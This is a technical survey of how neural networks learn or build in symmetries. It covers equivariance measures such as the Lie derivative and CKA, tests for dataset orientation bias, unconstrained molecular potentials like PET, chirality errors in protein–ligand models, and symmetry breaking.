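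Their alternative turns each picture into a list of 70 numbers and learns a matrix φ that represents one rotation step. Multiplying the list by φ⁻¹ twice should undo a rotation of 72°. During training, the method undoes the rotations of two rotated copies of a digit and penalises any difference between the results. A second penalty encourages φ to bring the list back to its starting point after 70 steps. For a test picture of unknown orientation, the method tries every possible rotation and selects the one that brings the picture closest to known upright examples. Its accuracy stayed nearly flat across all ten orientations.

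This success required training data that included the rotation of each copy, which an ordinary classifier doesn't get. The task also differed from transfer between classes, because every digit lacked the same five orientations. Dinh and Deny note that nobody has yet shown that such methods work outside the training range on large, complex datasets.

There is no general computational barrier to finding an unknown symmetry. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi et al., 2026) studies regression where the true function is invariant under an unknown part H of a known finite group G. If H makes up at least a quarter of G, the paper's algorithm can recover H by sampling transformations from G and using the data, then make the fitted function exactly invariant under H. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of examples and the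 dimension of the data. But the main analysis assumes uniformly distributed inputs, so it does not cover a dataset with no upright 5s.

### The Lie derivative

For large classifiers, researchers have mostly measured what happens when a picture moves very slightly. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, did this for 410 image classifiers that other groups had already trained. Let T_t be the transformation that shifts a picture by *t* pixels, and let S_t be the effect this shift ought to have on the output. The Lie derivative of a model *f* at a picture *x* is

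Lf(x) = d/dt [S_t⁻¹ f(T_t x)] at t = 0

For a classifier, S_t is the identity, so the Lie derivative is the rate at which the class scores change as the picture starts to move. Gruver and colleagues square the derivative's length, average over pictures and divide by the number of outputs to get the *local equivariance error*. Suppose a shift of 0.1 pixels lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises that of "not cat" from 0.10 to 0.12. The two rates are about −0.2 and 0.2 per pixel, so the error for this picture is about (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04.

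The same definition works for rotations and other continuous transformations. If the Lie derivative is zero for every input, the model is exactly equivariant under all rotations, because any rotation is a series of tiny ones. But a small Lie derivative on upright photographs is little evidence of how the model handles upside-down ones, because it measures only the effect of tiny rotations from upright.

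More accurate classifiers tended to have lower equivariance error for shifts. Convolutional networks had no clear advantage over transformers of the same accuracy, although designers chose convolution partly for its treatment of shifts. Some transformers were more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks. The pattern was similar for rotations and for shifts of up to ten pixels. Larger models, more training data and better training methods could all reduce the error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. The study compared existing models, so it does not establish that equivariance caused their higher accuracy.

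### How fine detail breaks shift symmetry

Gruver and colleagues trace much of the error to aliasing, which occurs when a pattern is too fine for the pixel grid and shows up as a coarser one. For example, a wave with seven cycles across a row of ten pixels can produce the same pixel values as a wave with three cycles. If the original wave moves right, the three-cycle wave moves left, 7/3 times as far. Later layers receive only the pixel values, so they respond as if the pattern had moved left.

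Aliasing can arise inside a network even if the picture itself has no detail fine enough to cause it. Many convolutional networks repeatedly reduce the resolution of their internal images, and a coarser grid cannot hold all the detail of the finer one. Activation functions also contribute. Applying ReLU to a smooth wave cuts off its lower half and leaves sharp corners, which contain very high frequencies. Transformers have the same problem, particularly in the first step, which divides the picture into patches.

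The Lie derivative can show where in the network the error arises, because it obeys a chain rule. For a layer *h* followed by the rest of the network *f*,

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

The second term is the error of layer *h* multiplied by the derivative *df* of the later layers, which can enlarge or shrink that error. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts as for rotations and changes of scale. This supports aliasing as a shared cause, since convolution itself gives special treatment only to shifts.

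### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Learned equivariance also weakens outside the training data. Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance error was lowest on the training photographs, higher on new photographs of the same kind, and highest on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. A test on ordinary photographs may therefore underestimate the equivariance error on unfamiliar inputs.

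They also took a large transformer pretrained on other images and trained it further on digits at random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six architectures built for rotation. This is consistent with Perin and Deny's results, because the training data contained every digit at angles all around the circle. The transformer had to classify new handwriting at familiar angles, which the networks in Perin and Deny's experiment also did well.

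### Looking inside without assuming a rule

Computing the Lie derivative requires choosing S_t, the effect that a transformation should have on the output. This choice is obvious for class labels but may not be for a hidden layer. When a picture is rotated, the layer's feature maps might rotate with it, but the responses of different filters might also swap or mix. A measure that assumes a simple rotation would show an error even if the layer followed another rule perfectly.

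*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) avoids this choice by measuring the normalised mutual information between a layer's response to a picture and its response to the rotated picture. This is 1 when each response completely determines the other, as in an equivariant layer, and 0 when they are unrelated.

One test ran all 65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 4×4 pixels through two simple filters. A filter that treats all four directions alike scored 1 for every quarter turn. A filter that detects horizontal changes scored 0.195 for turns of 90° and 270°, but 1 for a half turn, because a half turn reverses the sign of its response, which is a perfectly predictable change. A measure that checked only whether the response turned with the picture would have reported a large error for the half turn.

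Any layer that preserves all the information in the picture scores 1, even if it scrambles the pixels, so a score of 1 does not show that a layer does anything useful with the symmetry. Estimating mutual information is also impractical for the long lists of continuous numbers in a real network.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities. With a hundred pictures, for example, the first table lists how similar the layer's responses are for every pair, and the second lists the same after all the pictures have been rotated. CKA is 1 if the two tables agree after centring, up to an overall scale. They must agree in this way if rotating the pictures only rotates or reflects the layer's responses.

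They compared CKA with a version of the Lie derivative measure on small networks that process sets of points in a plane. In both columns, lower values mean greater equivariance.

| Network | Lie derivative measure | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated copies | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

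The Lie derivative measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last because the measure assumed the wrong rule for the output. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's output barely depends on the input. CKA puts the four networks in the expected order. Schlesinger and colleagues also found that the equivariance score of *SEIS*, from the first section, drops for some exactly equivariant networks whose filters mix when the image is rotated.

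Their criticism matters most for hidden layers and for outputs that should rotate. It does not overturn the main comparison by Gruver and colleagues, because class scores should stay the same when a picture moves. CKA alone cannot show that a classifier is invariant. If a network swapped its scores for "cat" and "dog" whenever a picture was rotated, CKA would still be 1.

CKA also misses aliasing, which the Lie derivative can detect. When Schlesinger and colleagues reduced the resolution of one layer's output without smoothing it first, the true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217. CKA remained at 0.999 because the aliasing changed every response slightly but barely changed the similarities between pictures.

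CKA measurements showed that augmentation made the last layer more equivariant on most of the tasks tested, including recognising objects and predicting fluid flow. Adding colour to black-and-white pictures was an exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

### When the orientation carries information

In the examples so far, the correct label has been the same in every orientation, but rotating a digit can change its label. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and a rotation-invariant classifier must give it the same label as an upright 6. If every 9 were exactly an upside-down 6 and the two digits were equally common, an invariant classifier could get only half of them right. Rotation augmentation would then remove orientation, the only clue that tells the two digits apart.

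Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, propose a test of whether a dataset has a preferred orientation. It needs no labels:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Apply a random rotation to every example in one half.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an example came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples, which they prepare in the same way.

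If all orientations are equally likely in the original data, no network can tell original pictures from rotated ones with better than 50% accuracy. If every original picture is upright and the group is the four quarter turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. A quarter of the "rotated" pictures are turned by zero degrees and stay upright, so an eighth of all the pictures are upright but come from the rotated half. If the original pictures are upright or upside down equally often, the best possible accuracy falls to 75%.

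The test gave 86.9% for MNIST under quarter turns, almost the maximum. It gave 93.9% under rotations in space for ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 three-dimensional computer models of objects. Lawrence and colleagues then compared classifiers on test data in the original orientation and after random rotations.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, original orientation | Accuracy, random rotations |
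|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no augmentation | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| MNIST, augmentation | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40, no augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| ModelNet40, augmentation | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Augmentation only slightly lowered accuracy on upright MNIST digits, because most digits remain recognisable when rotated and handwritten 6s and 9s usually differ in small ways. On upright ModelNet40 objects, it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Without augmentation, both classifiers performed very badly on rotated data. A quarter of the digits in the rotated MNIST set were still upright, and the unaugmented network classified only about 21% of the others correctly. Augmentation is therefore worth using on ModelNet40 unless future objects will always be upright.

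Other datasets have a preferred orientation that nobody intended. QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, scored 98.3%, apparently because the software that generated the molecular shapes aligns them by default. A similar test on text descriptions of crystals distinguished the original order of the atoms from a random one 95% of the time. The physics does not depend on either convention. Beck and Ochs point out that positions in natural images are not equivalent either, because pictures have edges and tend to centre on objects.

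Augmentation did not significantly harm predictions for most properties in QM9, even when the test molecules kept their original orientation, and it sometimes helped. To find out why ModelNet40 was different, Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the labels from the orientation alone. They obtained the orientation from an untrained equivariant network, whose output rotates with the object. For ModelNet40 this gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotations had removed the orientation information. For the three QM9 properties they tested, the orientation reduced the prediction error by only about 2% to 5%. A preferred orientation therefore seems worth keeping mainly when it helps to predict the answer.

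They also analysed augmentation in linear regression, where the true function is invariant but the data have a preferred orientation. Suppose there are n training examples and d features, of which d₀ are invariant. If n is larger than d + 1 and the labels contain noise with variance σ², the expected error is σ²d/(n − d − 1) without augmentation and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) with full augmentation. For n = 101, d = 50, d₀ = 10 and σ² = 1, augmentation lowers the expected error from 1 to 0.11. But if there are more features than examples, augmentation can raise the error. This can happen when some orientation-dependent features correlate strongly with the invariant ones, because augmentation then discards useful information.

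The theory explains how augmentation can hurt, but not why it helps on datasets as strongly aligned as QM9. One possible reason is that small parts of an object can point in many directions even when the whole object is aligned. The accuracy of Lawrence and colleagues' test fell from 98.3% on whole molecules in QM9 to 65.9% on small neighbourhoods of atoms, and from 96.6% on complete objects in ModelNet40 to 55.6% on groups of ten neighbouring points. A network that builds its answer from local pieces might therefore benefit from learning to recognise them in any orientation, though Lawrence and colleagues have not shown that this causes the improvement.

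## Molecular models without built-in rotational symmetry

Rotating a whole molecule in empty space leaves its energy exactly the same, and the force on each atom rotates with the molecule. Chemists now predict energies and forces with neural networks, and some of the most accurate of these networks have no rotational symmetry built in.

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and predicts their total energy. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves. A simulation program uses the forces to move the atoms a tiny step, computes new forces and repeats. The training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are thousands of times slower than the network.

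Reflecting or shifting the whole structure, or swapping identical atoms, does not change the energy either. The stress, which describes how strongly a crystal pushes or pulls on its surroundings in each direction, is equivariant, like the forces. The training data have these symmetries almost exactly. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* notes that some quantum-mechanical programs break them slightly because they calculate on a fixed grid of points.

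Every arrangement of atoms has one correct energy, so the best predictor under squared error is unique and therefore symmetric. If a trained model is asymmetric, the cause must be a limitation of the network or its training.

### Why some models stopped enforcing rotations

An equivariant network works with features that rotate in known ways. Each type of feature has an angular order λ and 2λ + 1 components. Order 0 is a single number that rotations don't change, such as the energy. Order 1 is a vector, such as a force. Order 2 has five components and describes, for example, how the stress differs between directions. Higher orders capture finer angular detail.

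The network combines these features with tensor products. In their simplest form, the computation they require grows as the sixth power of the highest order. Doubling that order multiplies the computation by 64, so designers rarely go above order 4.

Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, show how this limit can hurt predictions. They trained versions of MACE, a widely used equivariant network, to predict electronic properties with orders up to 6 from one slightly distorted gold crystal with 64 atoms. MACE could not fit the orders that even products of its features cannot represent. It did fit the orders that only such products can represent, but on 99 new crystals its predictions for them were often no better than predicting zero. The surroundings of each gold atom are nearly octahedral, and in a perfect octahedron the features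 of orders 1 to 3 vanish, so their products vanish too.

The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) describes each pair of neighbouring atoms by their distance and the vector between them, and it doesn't use tensor products. It combines these descriptions with attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine words. Shifting the whole structure doesn't change the vectors, and summing over atoms removes any dependence on their order, so these two symmetries are built in. But PET has to learn rotation and reflection symmetry from randomly rotated and reflected training structures.

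Some models also predict forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy. This makes them two to three times faster, but their forces may not conserve energy. Energy conservation is separate from rotational symmetry, and a model can have either one without the other.

### Measuring the error over all rotations

To measure how well PET learns the symmetry, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, rotate a structure *x*, run the model and rotate its prediction back. An equivariant model gives the same result every time. For other models, the group-averaged equivariance error A is the standard deviation of the results over all rotations and reflections:

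A² = ⟨‖f(gx)‖²⟩ − ‖⟨ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx)⟩‖²

The angle brackets stand for an average over the group. For the classifier that gave a photograph 0.9 and its mirror image 0.7, A is 0.1.

Suppose a model predicts an energy of 10 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between one of the molecule's bonds and the vertical axis. Over all rotations, cos θ averages 0 and its square averages 1/3, so A = √(1/3) ≈ 0.58.

A second measure, B, splits any output or hidden feature into parts that transform differently under rotation. In the example, the 10 has order 0 and the cos θ has order 1. Their mean squares are 100 and 1/3, so order 0 makes up 99.7% of the total. The rest is error, because a true energy contains only order 0. The Lie derivative can locate the layer where an error arises, and B identifies the kind of error.

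B also separates ordinary features from "pseudo" features, which get an extra sign change under reflection. The simplest is a pseudoscalar, a number that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection, so it can be used to distinguish a left-handed molecule from a right-handed one.

Domina and colleagues trained PET for 2,000 epochs on a varied set of molecules and materials. For each test structure, they divided the equivariance error by the model's total error. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stresses.

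At these ratios, perfect symmetry would improve accuracy little. A model's mean squared error, averaged over orientations, equals the squared error of its orbit average plus A². If A is 31% of the root-mean-square error, orbit averaging lowers that error by about 5%, since √(1 − 0.31²) ≈ 0.95. If A is 10%, the reduction is 0.5%.

### How the symmetry appears during training

Before training and for about the first 20 epochs, PET's energy, force and stress outputs were all almost entirely order 0. The force output then abruptly became mostly order 1, and at the same time the contamination of the energy dropped to almost nothing. The order-2 part of the stress emerged only after about 200 epochs.

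The equivariance error of PET's stress predictions rose at first because the model began by predicting stresses close to zero, and a prediction of zero is perfectly symmetric. A model can therefore have a low equivariance error without having learned anything.

PET's inputs partly explain the delays. They are distances, which have order 0, and vectors, which have order 1, so the network must build every other type of feature by combining these. Domina and colleagues tested this with two difficult targets. The first was a pseudoscalar for 1,000 distorted copies of bromochlorofluoromethane, a small molecule that differs from its mirror image. They calculated it by summing triple products of vectors between atoms, a · (b × c), which change sign under reflection. For about 120 epochs PET made almost no progress. Then pseudo features appeared in several layers at once, and the error fell steeply.

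The second target was the order-8 part of the electron density, which describes where a molecule's electrons are. Standard PET failed to learn it in 2,000 epochs and ended up predicting zero. Domina and colleagues then replaced the input vectors with solid spherical harmonics, standard functions that describe a direction at several angular orders. Inputs up to order 2 did not help, but the same network learned the target with inputs up to order 4 or 8, which required almost no extra computation.

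They also tried to repair a finished model by refitting only its last layer, with a penalty on the squared equivariance error. This takes one pass through the training structures in many orientations. Most outputs improved only modestly, which suggests that the random rotations in training had already removed most of the equivariance error. The exception was the stress, which PET had learned late. The refit could halve its equivariance error while raising the total error by less than 1%.

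In the later experiments by Abbott and colleagues, the standard inputs were enough because the targets included low orders as well as high ones. Enlarging PET from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters reduced the equivariance error and the remaining error together, but for orders 3 and 4 of the electron density, the equivariance error was still at least half the remaining error. In ensembles of N networks, the equivariance error fell roughly as 1/√N, as the theory of ensembles predicts.

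### Why the same models can fail a symmetry test

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* seems to contradict these results. The October 2026 study scored 64 models on fourteen physical requirements, including rotational symmetry. Most families of models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1 for rotations. The unconstrained models PET, ORB and AllScAIP scored about 0.000.

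The test applies eight random rotations to a cluster of 13 atoms and measures the average change in energy, d_E, and in the forces after rotating them back, d_F. The score is

S = exp(−(d_E / 1 meV + d_F / 1 meV/Å))

One meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and one ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat shorter than a typical chemical bond.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose its typical force error is 50 meV/Å and its equivariance error is 31% of that, or 15.5 meV/Å. Even if its energies were perfectly invariant, its score would be e^(−15.5), or about 0.0000002. To reach 0.98 with the same ratio, it would need a force error of about 0.065 meV/Å. The lowest force error in the study's fine-tuning experiment was 55 meV/Å.

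Domina and colleagues compare the symmetry violation with the model's other errors. The certification score is instead based on a fixed and very strict tolerance, so it doesn't show whether the violation is small beside those errors or dominates them. Models with built-in symmetry easily meet this tolerance because their violations come only from rounding in computer arithmetic.

This is the main reason PET's overall certification score is low. Its largest version averages 0.75 over the fourteen tests but scores only 0.11 overall, because the study combines the tests with a geometric mean, in which one score near zero pulls down the total. The study recommends adding rotated copies to the training data of unconstrained models, but PET already trains on randomly rotated structures.

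A separate test covers reflections. It takes a crystal whose mirror symmetry forbids one component of the stress and compares its stress with that of its inverted copy. Several models that pass the rotation test fail this one. One version of DPA-4, for example, scores 0.99 for rotations and 0.04 for reflections. The tolerance is also strict here, since a score of 0.04 corresponds to a violation of only about 0.3% of the stress. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted copy removes the violation completely but doubles the computation.

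### When small violations matter

Tiny errors can add up over the millions of steps that a long simulation may take. If a model's forces depend slightly on orientation, a molecule that keeps the same orientation gets the same wrong push at every step. *Pushing the limits* recommends rotating the whole structure at random before each step and rotating the forces back afterwards. The errors then point in varying directions and tend to cancel. This adds almost no computation, because the model still runs only once per step. Averaging over a grid of 24 rotations would reduce the error within each step, but it would require 24 runs per step.

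Violations can also change the outcome of a search for stable structures. Titanium can form a body-centred cubic crystal, which is unstable at low temperature. In an equivariant model, symmetry makes the force on every atom exactly zero, so a search that starts from this crystal stays there. The stress PET predicts is slightly uneven, and that was enough to push the crystal towards a more stable structure. Averaging over rotations and reflections delayed the change but did not prevent it. The violation is useful when searching for stable structures but a nuisance when studying the cubic crystal itself.

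Software that classifies crystals by their symmetry is particularly sensitive. In one experiment, PET relaxed 256,963 crystals, moving their atoms until the forces nearly vanished. The table shows how many kept their original symmetry according to the software, which ignores displacements smaller than a chosen tolerance.

| Forces | Tolerance 0.01 Å | Tolerance 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the energy | 70% | 88% |
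| Predicted directly | 16% | 81% |

Most of the crystals with directly predicted forces had therefore moved only slightly. Averaging over rotations and reflections raised the 16% to 77%. A small displacement can have almost no effect on physical properties. For example, a slight distortion barely changed the overall vibrational spectrum of titanium's stable form. But a program that chooses its next calculation based on the detected symmetry could still go wrong.

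Sometimes a model's predictions depend most on orientation where they are inaccurate for another reason. Abbott and colleagues used PET to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules, which show how the molecules absorb and scatter light. Most predictions were excellent, but the poor ones depended much more on the molecule's orientation. Averaging the poor predictions over 24 orientations brought an appreciable improvement for only one molecule. The errors probably came from a lack of similar molecules in the training data. Similarly, Domina and colleagues found that rotating the input to a network that classifies particle tracks in neutrino detectors tended to change its answer where the classification was already unreliable. In such cases, rotating the input is more useful for finding doubtful predictions than for correcting them.

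### How many copies each symmetry needs

Unconstrained models usually learn rotations but not shifts or swaps of atoms. *Pushing the limits* explains this by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to train on. It assumes that atoms can move by only about 0.1 Å from one copy to the next.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reversing all coordinates) | 2 |
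| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |
| Shifts in unlimited space | infinitely many |

The figure for rotations comes from an atom 4 Å from the centre, which can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms. Dividing this area by (0.1 Å)² gives about 20,000 positions. This leaves out rotations about the line from the centre through that atom, which would multiply the number by up to 250. Even five million copies would be far fewer than 30!, and a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

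Building in exact symmetry under shifts and reorderings also takes little computation, since a model only needs to use relative positions and sum over atoms. Nearly all modern models therefore build in these two symmetries. Whether to build in rotational symmetry is contested, because doing so takes a lot of computation and models can feasibly learn it instead.

The number of copies doesn't fully determine how hard a symmetry is to learn, because the network also has to construct features that transform in the right way. Inversion needs only two copies, yet PET took about 120 epochs to begin learning a target that changes sign under inversion.

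### Built-in symmetry at scale

If a network can learn a symmetry from enough data, the advantage of building it in might disappear as models grow. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), using simulations of colliding solid objects. They trained an ordinary transformer and a closely matched equivariant one to predict the objects' next positions. The computation ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

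The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. The fitted curves for the best achievable error with C operations were

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

On these curves, the ordinary network needs roughly ten to twenty times as much computation to match the equivariant one. Its error is 2.3 times as large at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as large at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the gap would eventually close.

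The equivariant network's advantage might be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. Equivariant networks consist of many small operations that use graphics processors less efficiently. The ordinary network also matched the equivariant one on a small dataset when it was trained with augmentation for thousands of passes.

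More recent work on molecules is more favourable to unconstrained models. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials Without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) added a second network that predicts how the main network's internal description of a molecule should change when the molecule is rotated, and penalised any mismatch during training. With one million training molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for ordinary augmentation. With four million, the two methods had similar energy errors, but the new method still predicted forces better. These runs lasted only five epochs, which probably put augmentation at a disadvantage, since it tends to need many passes through the data. After 80 epochs, models trained with the extra penalty performed comparably to leading equivariant ones.

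In *Pushing the limits*, a PET model with 730 million parameters matched the best equivariant models on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the stable materials a model finds with how often its predictions of stability are right, was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for the equivariant model eSEN. On a benchmark of small molecules and protein fragments, another PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. It trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN, but each epoch took less computation, so the total was probably similar.

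These comparisons do not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the models also differ in size, design and training. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, argue that most such models, including equivariant transformers, can represent much the same interactions. They attribute the differences largely to how the models combine their features and how training adjusts them, and argue that the training data ultimately determine the quality. Equivariance can also make training harder, as it did for some of the student networks. The study by Brehmer and colleagues remains the better controlled test, but its models were small and its task was not molecular. For molecules, the evidence shows that built-in rotational symmetry is unnecessary for top accuracy, but not that removing it causes the improvement.

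### Protein–ligand models and mirror images

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, including ligands, which are small molecules that bind to proteins. Many drugs are ligands. The model starts with atoms at random positions and removes the randomness in 200 steps. Earlier versions of AlphaFold had rotational symmetry built in, but AlphaFold 3 learns it from randomly rotated examples. Several other models, such as Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3, share this general design.

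One exception is Pearl, a model from the company Genesis Molecular AI that has rotational symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one of the model's five predictions was both accurate and physically valid for 85.2% of the structures in one benchmark, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. Pearl also trained on a large set of artificial structures and used more information from related complexes. Its performance rose with the amount of artificial data, so the improvement can't be credited to symmetry alone.

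Reflections need different treatment from rotations. Four different groups attached to a carbon atom can be arranged in two ways that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and no rotation turns one into the other. Chemists call such an atom a stereocentre and its handedness chirality. Reflecting an entire system leaves its energy unchanged, so an energy model should be invariant under reflection. But a structure predictor receives the ligand's handedness as part of its input, so it is wrong if it predicts the opposite form. Its data are symmetric under reflection only if the specified handedness changes along with the structure.

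A model that returns the wrong mirror-image form of a molecule treats the two forms as interchangeable, although the data distinguish them. A rotation-invariant classifier that confuses 6 and 9 makes a similar mistake. Too much built-in symmetry could cause this error. If a model had exact reflection symmetry and received the handedness only as a label that reflection leaves unchanged, it would produce both forms equally often, whatever the label was.

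*PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for predicting how ligands bind to proteins. Most models of the AlphaFold 3 type, including AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, produced ligands with the wrong chirality. Boltz-1x avoided this by using physical rules to steer each prediction.

The training objective may partly explain these errors. In *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that it mostly rewards accurate atom positions and doesn't directly penalise wrong chirality. A predicted structure can therefore be accurate overall and still contain a stereocentre of the wrong hand. For 26% of the 66 targets in one benchmark, none of AlphaFold 3's five predictions was physically valid, though this figure also includes other faults, such as overlapping atoms and distorted bonds.

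Chirality is easy to check. If a, b and c are the vectors from a stereocentre to three of its neighbours, taken in a fixed order, the sign of a · (b × c) gives the handedness. PET was slow to learn this kind of triple product. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues calculate the sign while the model is placing the atoms, and if it is wrong, they move the atoms to restore the specified handedness. Other corrections separate overlapping atoms and repair distorted bonds.

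With these corrections, every target in five benchmarks had a physically valid prediction, for both Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. The method needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time, but the corrections have to be made late, because the noise the model adds during roughly the first 150 of its 200 steps erases small corrections. In one test, correcting only during those steps left 2% of the predictions valid, while correcting only during the last 40 steps made all of them valid.

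## Symmetric inputs with less symmetric answers

Sometimes the right answer has less symmetry than the input, so a model that keeps all the symmetry gets it wrong. For example, an equivariant model that starts from the unstable titanium crystal cannot move away from that structure.

Suppose a network receives the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and has to stretch it into a rectangle with corners (±1.5, ±0.5). The upright rectangle with corners (±0.5, ±1.5) would be an equally good answer.

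### Curie's principle

No equivariant network can do this. If a transformation *g* leaves the input *x* unchanged, then gx = x, and therefore

f(x) = f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

The first step holds because *x* and *gx* are the same input, and the second is the definition of equivariance. So *g* leaves the output unchanged too, and the output is at least as symmetric as the input. Physicists call this Curie's principle, after Pierre Curie, who argued in 1894 that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects.

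A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but not the rectangle, so transforming the square into the rectangle is impossible whatever the weights are. Transforming a rectangle into a square is allowed because it only adds symmetry.

Removing the constraint does not solve the problem by itself. If the training data contain both rectangles equally often and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction for any network is their average. The corner (1, 1) should move to (1.5, 0.5) for one rectangle and (0.5, 1.5) for the other, which average to (1, 1). The best prediction is the original square, which is never a correct answer.

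### Finding the missing input

In *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020) trained one equivariant network to turn a rectangle into a square and another to turn a square into a rectangle. The first learned quickly and accurately, but the second never succeeded, however long it trained. The networks represented where each point should go as a signal on a sphere around it, with a peak in the right direction. When the input was the square, the signal had two equal peaks, one for each possible rectangle, because the network had averaged the two signals. Averaging the positions instead would have hidden both possibilities.

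The gradient of the loss can show what information the network lacks. Give it an extra input *b*, initially zero, that changes sign when the square makes a quarter turn, as the function x² − y² does. A simple equivariant rule could then move the corner (1, 1) to (1 + cb, 1 − cb), where *c* is a weight. If the training data always contain the wide rectangle, the squared error at this corner is

(1 + cb − 1.5)² + (1 − cb − 0.5)² = 2(cb − 0.5)²

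At *b* = 0, the slope of the error with respect to *b* is −2*c*. Unless *c* is zero, gradient descent on the input moves *b* away from zero until *cb* = 0.5 and the error is zero.

The gradient does not move unsuitable inputs away from zero. Suppose the extra input is instead an arrow in the plane. Mirroring everything left to right leaves both the square and the rectangle unchanged but reverses the arrow's horizontal part. The loss is therefore the same for an arrow pointing left as for one pointing equally far right, so its horizontal slope at zero is zero. The same argument applies to the vertical part. As in Palais's proof, the gradient keeps every symmetry that the input and the target share, so it can only introduce asymmetries needed to produce the target.

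Smidt and colleagues gave their network extra inputs of many types, all starting at zero, and alternated between training the weights and adjusting the inputs. A penalty kept unnecessary inputs small. Four inputs grew, including x² − y². All four distinguish horizontal from vertical while keeping the rectangle's symmetry. The data were not enough to single out one of them, but penalizing higher angular orders would leave only x² − y². Standard tables of symmetry groups give the same function. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter.

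Smidt and colleagues then applied the method to perovskites, crystals built from octahedra that share corners. In the most symmetric form, the octahedra stand upright on a cubic grid, but in many perovskites they tilt. The network had to turn the cubic structure into a tilted one, which crystallographers label Pnma. It could learn a separate extra input for the atom at the centre of each octahedron, and each of these inputs became a rotation axis. The axes had equal strength but alternated in direction from one octahedron to the next, which agreed with the published symmetry analysis. When the researchers trained an identical model but ruled out part of this pattern, it produced a structure with intermediate symmetry, Imma.

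### When every answer is equally likely

The method works because the training data always show the same rectangle. If the two rectangles are equally common, their slopes of −2c and 2c cancel, and *b* stays at zero.

The same difficulty affects networks that learn asymmetric weights. In *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023), extra trainable weights can loosen the layers' equivariant design. After training, these weights indicate which symmetries the data break, for example in turbulent flow. This is useful for explicit breaking, such as a magnet in an external field that nobody recorded. But as Xie and Smidt (2024) point out in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, such a network has no asymmetry to learn when the data contain all the transformed answers equally often. This happens with magnets that cool without an external field, because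 their direction of magnetisation is random. The network is also no longer guaranteed to treat a rotated input correctly.

When a symmetry breaks spontaneously, the correct description is a *set* of answers. The set {wide rectangle, upright rectangle} has all the symmetry of the square, although neither rectangle does. So a model can preserve the symmetry of the problem and still return a rectangle, if something else picks one from the set.

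### Why nearly symmetric inputs matter too

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, prove that for a finite group acting on lists of real numbers, the symmetric inputs have zero volume, so random noise almost never produces one. They give three reasons why symmetric inputs still matter. Many inputs, such as graphs, are discrete. Physical systems often favour symmetric states. And ReLU sets many values inside a network to zero, which can make a hidden layer's output symmetric even if the input was not.

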